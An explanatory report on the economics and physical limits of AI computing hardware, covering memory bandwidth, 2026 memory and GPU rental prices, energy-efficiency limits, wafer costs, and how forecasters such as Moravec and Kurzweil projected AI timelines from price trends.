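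The chip produces about 57 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with ten times the peak speed and the same memory would produce tokens at the same rate.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. With about 280 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. In practice, the gains from adding users run out sooner, because the chip also has to store and read back a processed form of each user's conversation. Training uses more of the chip's peak speed because it processes many pieces of text together. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 also helps, because it halves the bytes to fetch and gives a single user tokens twice as fast.

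Arithmetic speed has been growing faster than memory bandwidth for years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth grew by 32.5% a year, so the number of operations a chip must do on each byte it reads to run at full speed doubled every two and a half years. The ratio grew even though Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor, in 2016. Its first processor with HBM read data more than twice as fast as the best model of the previous generation.

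But HBM is expensive, so memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years, without adjusting for inflation. For work like the single-user chatbot, this rate is a better guide to falling costs than the two-year doubling in peak arithmetic.

### Chip, memory and rental prices in 2026

The price-performance series from Epoch AI ends in December 2025, so it can't show what happened in 2026.

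Memory prices changed most. *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory chips (DRAM) would rise by 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that they did, and that TrendForce expected another 58 to 63% in the second quarter. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) put the third-quarter rise at 13 to 18%. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of 10 to 15% for the fourth. Together, these increases would roughly quadruple prices within a year.

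Three of the four figures are forecasts, but sales data also show prices rising. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. TrendForce expects prices to rise less in 2027 but not to fall.

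The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on AI chips got more expensive later than ordinary memory. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains that HBM prices lagged behind the market in 2026 because the three big manufacturers set them once a year. The firm expects HBM prices to multiply in 2027, with the newest type, HBM4, at $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a higher forecast of $53 from the investment firm Bernstein, up from about $17.

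This affects the value of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026. Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, which would cost about $4,800 at the old price and $15,300 at Bernstein's. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 Rubin chips will cost large cloud companies $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware. Bernstein considers the $7.8 million estimate out of date and expects $9.1 million.

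Whether Rubin is better value depends on the precision. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 4 and 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. The GB300 matches the GB200 at 8 and 16 bits and is about 1.5 times as fast at 4. Memory bandwidth per rack, in specifications that INDmoney reproduces from Nvidia, rises from 576 to 1,580 trillion bytes a second. Dividing by the two price estimates gives:

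| Rubin rack compared with GB300 rack | Speed | Per dollar at $7.8 million | Per dollar at $9.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

On these estimates, 16-bit arithmetic gets more expensive from one generation to the next. Memory bandwidth per dollar improves by 20 to 40%, a good gain for a measure that usually improves slowly. These figures are rough, because the prices are analysts' guesses and Nvidia calls its specifications preliminary. GB300 racks may also have become more expensive during 2026, which would make the comparison more favorable to Rubin. Epoch AI's series would show a different result because it counts only the price of the chip, not the rest of the server.

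TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage take up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take up 68% in 2027. Morgan Stanley estimates that memory makes up about 25% of the cost of a Rubin rack. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the companies are also buying very large amounts of memory for other machines.

Customers who rent chips saw the change sooner. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 market participants. Demand for AI services grew faster than the supply of chips, so rents rose even though most observers had expected them to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Rising memory costs made the shortage worse, because server manufacturers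 raised prices by more than their costs had increased, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new installations. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

H100 rents kept rising. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 an hour in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. A dollar bought up to 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations on an H100 at $1.70 an hour, but up to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ at $2.74, or 38% less. The exact drop in operations per dollar is uncertain because the two prices come from different indexes, but SemiAnalysis' figures alone show a 28% drop by March.

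Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares median advertised rents in October 2024 and November 2026. Rents fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group of chips, but rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023 and from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group. Part of the increase for the newest group may reflect a change in which chip models were on offer.

The shortage interrupted the fall in prices, but chips kept improving. An H100 does as much work per hour as it did in 2023, and its rent rose because demand grew. If supply catches up, renters should see the gains of Blackwell and Rubin in lower prices, but they hadn't by late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, about 3.5 times the H100's price in October. The B200 is only 2.3 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so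 a customer who needed that precision paid about 50% more per operation on the B200 than on the H100.

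## What physical and economic limits does the trend face?

Conventional chips can probably become another two or three hundred times more energy-efficient before they reach physical limits. At the recent rate of improvement, that would take until the early 2040s. Chipmakers' plans for the next ten years cover only a small part of this gain. The fall in cost may already have stalled, because wafers of the newest transistors are so expensive that each transistor may cost no less than in the previous generation.

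### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer can't erase information without giving off heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the machine resets it to 0 in both cases. The cell had two possible states before and has one afterwards, so its entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell lost, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is:

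energy to erase one bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvins (27 °C) the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Today's chips use vastly more. Nvidia lists its newest AI chip, Rubin, at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts its power rating at 2,300 watts:

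2,300 ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation

For the previous chip, Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia gives 1,400 watts and 15,000 trillion operations a second, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules each.

Rubin's figure is 23 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. If an operation erased only one bit, that gap would leave room for more than 24 doublings, enough to last into the 2070s at one every two years. An operation erases many bits, so the gap is smaller. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in any one cycle, an operation takes at least 30 switches, which cuts the gap to about 760,000 times.

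Each switch also has to be reliable. Heat jostles the electrons in a transistor, and the chance that it flips a bit held by an energy barrier E is very roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, and the bit is useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz, so with a tenth of them active it makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. To keep the expected number of errors below one a year, the barrier has to be about 61 kT, or 90 times Landauer's minimum. With this higher minimum, the gap is a factor of about 8,600.

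*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a forum post, estimates that a transistor in a chip made in 2020 used 1,175 times Landauer's minimum energy per switch. If reliable switching takes 90 times the minimum, the energy per switch can fall only by a factor of 13.

Most of the remaining gap comes from moving data. Ho and colleagues list typical energy costs per bit, which for a 16-bit number come to:

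| Action | Energy in picojoules (10⁻¹² joules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 |
| Moving the number across a chip | 10 |
| Moving it to another chip | 16–160 |
| Reading it from main memory | 80 |

Reading one number from memory takes as much energy as about 500 operations. AI chips keep the average energy per operation down by using each number many times after fetching it.

### How much further conventional chips can go

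Ho and colleagues combined these costs in a simple model:

energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²

The first part is the energy for the transistors and the second is the energy for charging the wires between them. For each quantity, they estimated how far engineers might push it:

| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
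|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, compared with today | a tenth | the same |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

They then drew random combinations from these ranges, and the geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, because simple multiplication pairs every bit of one number with every bit of the other. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

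The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give the remaining room as 50 to 1,000 times. That range covers close to one standard deviation on each side, so there is about a one-in-three chance that the true limit is outside it.

A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a doubling every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave a rate of roughly 40% a year in November 2026. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2038. But at a fixed precision, Nvidia's chips have not kept up that pace:

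| Trillion operations per joule | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 8-bit | 2.9 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Lowest precision (8-bit on the H100, 4-bit on Rubin) | 2.9 | 15 | 5.3 |

Growth of 40% a year would have multiplied efficiency by 3.8 over four years. Only the gain from switching to shorter numbers was larger. (At Rubin's original power rating of 1,800 watts, its gains would be 28% larger.) The limit is still about 170 times Rubin's efficiency at 16 bits. If efficiency grows by 40% a year from now on, chips will reach the limit around 2042, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2037 to 2047.

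The estimate also assumes shorter wires and lower voltages than the industry expects. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a joint forecast by chip engineers, projected in 2022 that the distance between neighbouring gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. It also projected a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and no improvement in wire capacitance. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the middle of the range, the model gives a limit of 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule. That is only 16 times what Rubin achieves, or four doublings, which would take until about 2035.

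Ho and colleagues' estimate is also optimistic because it counts the wires within the arithmetic unit but not those to main memory. But their limit applies only to digital chips that compute with electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, considers machines without most of these restrictions. It assumes that an 8-bit operation erases ten bits and concludes that efficiency could rise by about six orders of magnitude if technology approached Landauer's limit. That estimate includes no extra energy for reliability or wires.

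Because computing uses electricity, a limit on energy efficiency also limits how far its cost can fall. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price. If chips became ten times cheaper but used as much power, electricity would cost as much as the hardware. A dollar's worth of electricity is enough for about 5 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations on an H100. At the estimated efficiency limit, it would be enough for 10²², however cheap the chips became.

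### Atoms, leakage, heat and delay

Transistors are further from the size of atoms than the names of chip generations suggest. A "2-nanometre" chip has no important part that is 2 nanometres wide, and PC Gamer reports that the roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, doesn't reach true 10-nanometre features until 2039.

Some parts are close to atomic limits, though. Lammers, writing for the trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest*, describes an experimental Intel transistor with a gate 6 nanometres long and a silicon channel 3 nanometres thick. The pattern of atoms in silicon repeats about every half nanometre, so the channel is only about six repeats thick. In thinner channels, electrons scatter off the surfaces, which reduces the current. Each transistor also needs electrical contacts and insulation, which take up most of the distance from one gate to the next.

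Leakage looked like the more urgent limit in the early 2000s, when the industry's roadmap predicted that it would soon account for most of a processor's power. It didn't, largely because manufacturers adopted FinFETs in the 2010s. In a FinFET, the channel is an upright fin with the gate around three sides, which gives the gate much better control. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each of the H100's transistors leaked as much as an older flat one, about 10 billionths of an ampere, the chip would waste 520 watts while idle. With FinFETs, the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a watt.

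Leakage still limits how far designers can lower the voltage. In theory, a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Complex circuits would then need so much error correction that the energy savings would probably disappear. One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that energy use was lowest at around 0.2 volts. Another put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage down and 0.3 to drive enough current. Since energy use depends on the square of the voltage, going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.5 would halve it, and going to 0.2 would cut it to a twelfth.

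Heat is a problem because chips' computing power has grown faster than their efficiency. The H100 gives off 700 watts from 8 square centimetres of silicon, about ten times as much per unit of area as a 2-kilowatt ring on an electric hob. Rubin is rated at more than three times that power, spread over more silicon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025), a rack of Blackwell chips draws up to 120 kilowatts, and Nvidia planned 600-kilowatt racks for 2027. These systems rely on liquid cooling. Cooling and losses in the racks may leave only about 60% of a data centre's electricity for useful AI work, according to NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. Better cooling could recover some of the rest, but this would be a one-time gain of less than a factor of two.

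Spreading a computer out makes it easier to cool, but its signals have further to travel. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes more than 600 cycles of the H100's clock to cross a 100-metre hall. Signals inside a chip travel more slowly because they have to charge the wires, and thinner wires slow them further because they have more resistance. Better insulation between the wires could lower their capacitance by a factor of four at most, and many of the suitable materials are too brittle to survive manufacturing. Capacitance per centimetre has stayed about the same since at least 2007.

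### New transistors and stacked chips

Chipmakers are now replacing the FinFET with the nanosheet transistor, in which the gate surrounds each of several thin horizontal sheets of silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures nearly all AI chips, uses nanosheets in its 2-nanometre process, N2. Semiconductor Digest reports that N2 is 14 to 15% faster at the same power, or uses 24 to 35% less power, than an improved version of the 3-nanometre process.

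N2 is already in mass production. One plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month by July 2026, according to Sohail's *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (2026). *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (Le Comptoir du Hardware, 2026) reports a company-wide target of 120,000 a month by the end of the year, 20% above the earlier plan.

CMOS circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which normally sit side by side. The next design, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), stacks one type on top of the other, so a circuit takes up less area even if its parts don't shrink. TrendForce reports that TSMC has gone from a single working CFET inverter, one of the simplest possible circuits, to a test circuit of about 1,000 transistors. That is still far fewer than the 208 billion transistors in Blackwell Ultra.

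IBM announced its own version in 2026. The company claims 50% more speed at the same power and 666 million transistors per square millimetre, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*. The H100 averages 98 million, but IBM's figure probably describes the densest kind of circuit, not a whole chip. Channels made of materials only a few atoms thick might come after CFETs, but Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* calls them "deep future territory".

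Manufacturers can also join or stack finished chips. Blackwell Ultra already consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC (2026) makes packages with 5.5 times the area of such a piece and plans one with 14 times the area for 2028, with room for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. In 2029 it intends to offer processors stacked directly on each other in its most advanced process.

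Stacking saves energy by shortening the wires, but it doesn't make the silicon cheaper, since a package with ten processors needs ten processors' worth of wafer. Flash memory makers, by contrast, add layers because that is now the cheapest way to fit in more memory cells, as SemiAnalysis explains. Processor makers can't easily do the same, because a processor's transistors are active much more often than memory cells and the heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones.

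### Light and reversible logic

Light can carry data with less loss than copper wires. Data centres already connect racks with optical fibre, but the parts that turn electrical signals into light usually sit in plug-in modules at the edge of a circuit board. TSMC scheduled production for 2026 of a version that fits inside the chip's package. By its own figures, this version doubles power efficiency and cuts delay to a tenth of a plug-in module's. The improvement applies only to communication, since the chip still uses electricity for arithmetic and for sending signals over its short internal wires.

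Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible gate outputs enough information to reconstruct its inputs. Because it erases nothing, Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat it gives off.

To benefit, the circuit must also recover the energy stored in its wires and transistors, which it can do by charging and discharging them gradually. If charging takes a time t, much longer than the circuit's natural delay RC (resistance times capacitance), the loss is about:

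energy lost ≈ (RC ÷ t) × capacitance × voltage²

Running ten times slower therefore cuts the loss about tenfold, but the same work then requires ten times as many chips. If electricity costs a tenth of the H100's purchase price, the energy savings would be almost 10% of that price, while the extra chips would add 900%. This would make sense only if hardware became very cheap compared with power. Ho and colleagues consider the approach very hard to build into digital CMOS chips, and TSMC's 2026 announcement of processes up to 2029 doesn't include it.

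### What a factory, a wafer and a transistor cost

A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion. In 2024 TSMC budgeted more than $65 billion for its first three factories in Arizona. If a $22 billion factory processes 30,000 wafers a month for five years, construction and equipment alone cost about $12,000 per wafer.

Press reports put TSMC's price for a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for a 3-nanometre one. *台積電2奈米漲價定調 催生三星先進製程替代論* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the market also expects 2-nanometre wafers to cost far more to produce than 3-nanometre ones. Rapidus, a new competitor, plans to charge around $20,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer in 2027, according to *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026).

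The cost of a transistor is the price of the wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a wafer costs 50% more, it has to hold 50% more working transistors to keep the cost of each one the same. TSMC has advertised a density gain of only about 15% from its 3-nanometre process to its 2-nanometre process. A 50% higher wafer price and a 15% density gain make each transistor about 30% more expensive, although the wafer prices are unofficial and big customers may pay less.

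Later processes leave even less room for price increases. TSMC's A13 process, due in 2029, saves 6% of the area of its predecessor, A14, so a price increase above about 6% would cancel the benefit. N2U, a 2028 version of the 2-nanometre process, is 2 to 3% denser than the version before it. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* that the increase will also apply to older processes, whose density won't change.

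Part of these increases reflects demand rather than manufacturing costs. Wang (2026) reports in *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* that orders for AI chips have given both companies more power over prices. TSMC calls its increase "not opportunistic". If Rapidus can make money at $20,000, much of TSMC's price is profit, but Rapidus is a newcomer and may sell at a loss to win customers.

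The wafer accounts for little of an AI chip's price. About 65 chips the size of the H100 fit on a wafer, so at $20,000 a wafer the silicon costs about $300 per chip, or perhaps twice that if half of the chips are faulty. The H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023. The rest of that price pays for memory, packaging, design and Nvidia's profit. Even if transistors never get cheaper again, the price of AI computing could fall substantially if competition reduced that profit. The prices of phones and ordinary PCs could fall much less this way, because their makers pay far less for each chip.

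### More researchers for every doubling

Each generation also takes more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Chip density grew at a roughly constant rate for decades, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold from its level in the early 1970s. This number is companies' research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so it includes the cost of better equipment. If the growth rate stayed constant, productivity per researcher must have fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to keep density growing at the same speed.

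Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the idea that this shows research getting "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. Going from 32 million to 64 million is a far bigger step than going from one to two, so it unsurprisingly takes many more people. The objection to the word is fair, but the same percentage gain still requires paying for 18 times as much research.

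AI companies' spending on chips currently pays for the research that sustains the trend. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, so spending on these chips must be rising by nearly 70% a year. Research effort needs to grow by only about 7% a year to offset falling research productivity, which the chip industry can easily afford as long as the AI boom lasts. If spending levelled off, research budgets would soon have to take up a growing share of sales.

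Extra spending also can't speed up every part of chip development. TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that developing a new process and bringing it to high-volume production now takes five to seven years, with no shortcuts. Any improvement in transistors from extra spending in 2026 will therefore appear mostly after 2030.

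### Failed predictions of the end, and the next ten years

Engineers have predicted the end of chip progress many times. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports on a white paper for the IRDS that predicted traditional scaling would stop around 2024, because there would be no room left for the contacts between gates. TSMC started making 2-nanometre CMOS chips in 2025. But the white paper also predicted that the cost of each chip would stop falling in 2024, and wafer prices suggest this was about right.

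Such forecasts often fail because they are based on some part of the technology staying the same. The prediction that leakage would dominate was based on flat transistors. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Frank estimated that the technology of the time could reach about 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt. Nvidia's Rubin chip reaches about 14 billion with quite different transistors, even though Nvidia has given 64-bit arithmetic low priority. Ho and colleagues' limit has the same weakness because it describes one kind of chip.

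Still, pessimists have sometimes been right. Voltage and clock rates levelled off in the 2000s and have improved little since. When one source of progress ended, engineers usually found another, though its benefit was often smaller or more specialised. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a look back at an earlier forecast, argues that people often greatly underestimate how far devices can shrink, but also notes that the roadmap's date for lines with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres moved from 2028 to 2033. It leaves open whether shrinking had hit a plateau or engineers kept finding easier ways to improve chips.

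Current roadmaps show progress continuing slowly. In imec's 2026 roadmap, as Tom's Hardware describes it, the distance between gates stays at 42 nanometres from the A10 generation to A5, which imec expects in 2035 or 2036, so almost all the gains in density have to come from stacking transistors and reducing the height of cells, the standard blocks that designers build circuits from. Between A5 and A3, expected in 2038, the gate distance falls from 42 to 39 nanometres and the cell height from 64 to 50. Together these changes make circuits about 1.4 times as dense, or roughly one doubling every five years.

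TSMC's schedule is firmer because it covers only the next few years, but it has slipped too. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that the A16 process has moved to 2027. TSMC doesn't plan to use the newest lithography machines, known as High-NA, before 2030, so it still has one major tool left to adopt. A14, due in 2028, will be 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power.

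If each new generation cuts power by 24 to 35%, as N2 did, and arrives every three years, manufacturing alone improves energy efficiency by 10 to 15% a year, or 2.5- to 4-fold over ten years. Growth of 40% a year would multiply efficiency by 29 over the same period, so chip designers would have to find another 7- to 12-fold improvement. Going from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers could provide about a fourfold gain if AI models still worked well at that precision, which is doubtful. Shorter wires, optical links and more specialised circuits would have to supply the rest. By the early 2030s, efficiency is more likely to be growing by about 20% a year than by 40%, unless CFETs arrive earlier or perform much better than the roadmaps assume.

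## How have forecasters used the trend to predict AI, and how did they do?

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra extended the falling price of computing to predict when AI would match people or transform the economy. Moravec and Cotra got the price roughly right, but their dates for AI now look too late. Kurzweil expected about 300 times more computing per dollar than anyone can buy in 2026, but his 2029 date for human-level AI looks the most plausible of the three.

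### The argument and its weakest premise

The standard argument has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs.
2. Extend the past trend in operations per dollar.
3. Find the year when a brain's worth of computing costs an affordable sum, such as $1,000.
4. Conclude that human-level AI will arrive around then.

The first three steps only give a date when the hardware will be good enough. The fourth also relies on the premise that the software will soon follow. Moravec (1998) states this premise openly in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get better computers.

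In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, however, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought computers were already fast enough in the 1970s. McCarthy believed that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, and no price trend can predict when those will happen.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying signals about edges and movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

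1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put its power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that share of his brainpower to chess, but the check is weak because nobody had measured the share.

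Moravec's estimates for the brain had risen tenfold twice. According to his 2004 account, he first counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹² per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He then scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain are larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

Other methods give higher figures. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of about 100 neurons and got 10¹⁶ per second. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Moravec objected to this kind of counting because much of a brain's switching may contribute little to the final result.

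The most thorough review is Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal at most about once a second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

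### How far the date moves

According to Moravec, a typical AI program in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS. Reaching his brain-scale figure of 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At one doubling every 18 months, the increase would take about 26 years, until 2024, which fits Moravec's forecast of cheap brain-scale hardware in the 2020s.

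The same calculation with other inputs gives:

| Brain's operations per second | Date if speed doubles every 1.5 years | Date if speed doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 2019 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2024 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's middle figure) | 2029 | 2050 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2036 | 2061 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of Carlsmith's range) | 2039 | 2067 |

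Lengthening the doubling time from 1.5 to 2.5 years delays Moravec's date by 18 years. Going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other shifts the date by 20 years at the faster rate and 33 at the slower, so uncertainty about the brain matters at least as much as uncertainty about the trend.

The past growth rate depends on the period measured. AI Impacts found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years, but tenfold every eight years over the previous 75. Starting from the same 500 MIPS, the first rate gives a forecast of 2019 and the second gives 2040.

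### How reliable is a price trend?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past trends predict the cost of a technology. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

ln(next year's cost) = ln(this year's cost) + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change. Each shock is permanent, so after a bad year the best forecast starts from the new, higher cost and doesn't assume a return to the old line. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is roughly:

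σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks adding up, and the second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that grows with every year of the forecast.

For transistor prices, Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of data, or 37 yearly changes. The drift was −0.50 and σ was 0.24. A ten-year forecast therefore works out as follows:

- The expected change is −5.0, which makes transistors e⁵, or about 150 times, cheaper.
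- The error has a standard deviation of 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or 0.86, which is a factor of 2.4.
- A range of two standard deviations runs from about 27 to 820 times cheaper.

The real errors were larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this widens the range to between 15 and 1,500 times cheaper. Even so, at this average rate of decline, a tenfold error in price shifts the date of reaching a target by less than five years.

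They tested the method by making forecasts from every possible past year, using only the data available at that point. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting, though, because they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant fall, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to drop.

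The method also forecasts poorly after a lasting change in the drift. Up to 2006, the cost of computing on ordinary processors fell about as fast as transistor prices. A forecast made that year using the same drift and shocks would have been a 13,000-fold fall by 2025, with a range from 400-fold to 440,000-fold. The actual fall was less than 32-fold.

An alternative is Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft costs. It holds that a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested it on 51 products and found that it predicts costs about as well as a simple time trend. They explain that the two are hard to tell apart when production grows at a steady rate. If production doubles every year and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs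 fall by 20% a year, as they would if only time mattered.

The two forecasts differ when production growth changes. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold. If Wright's law explains the whole improvement, each doubling of production cuts costs by 26%. If production growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, performance per dollar would double every 3.9 years instead of every 1.7. But falling prices may also increase production, since people buy more chips when they cost less.

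### Exponential or faster?

Moravec thought progress was speeding up. His chart of MIPS per $1,000 curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Kurzweil published a similar chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). This chart adds little independent evidence, because its list of sources, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes Moravec's data.

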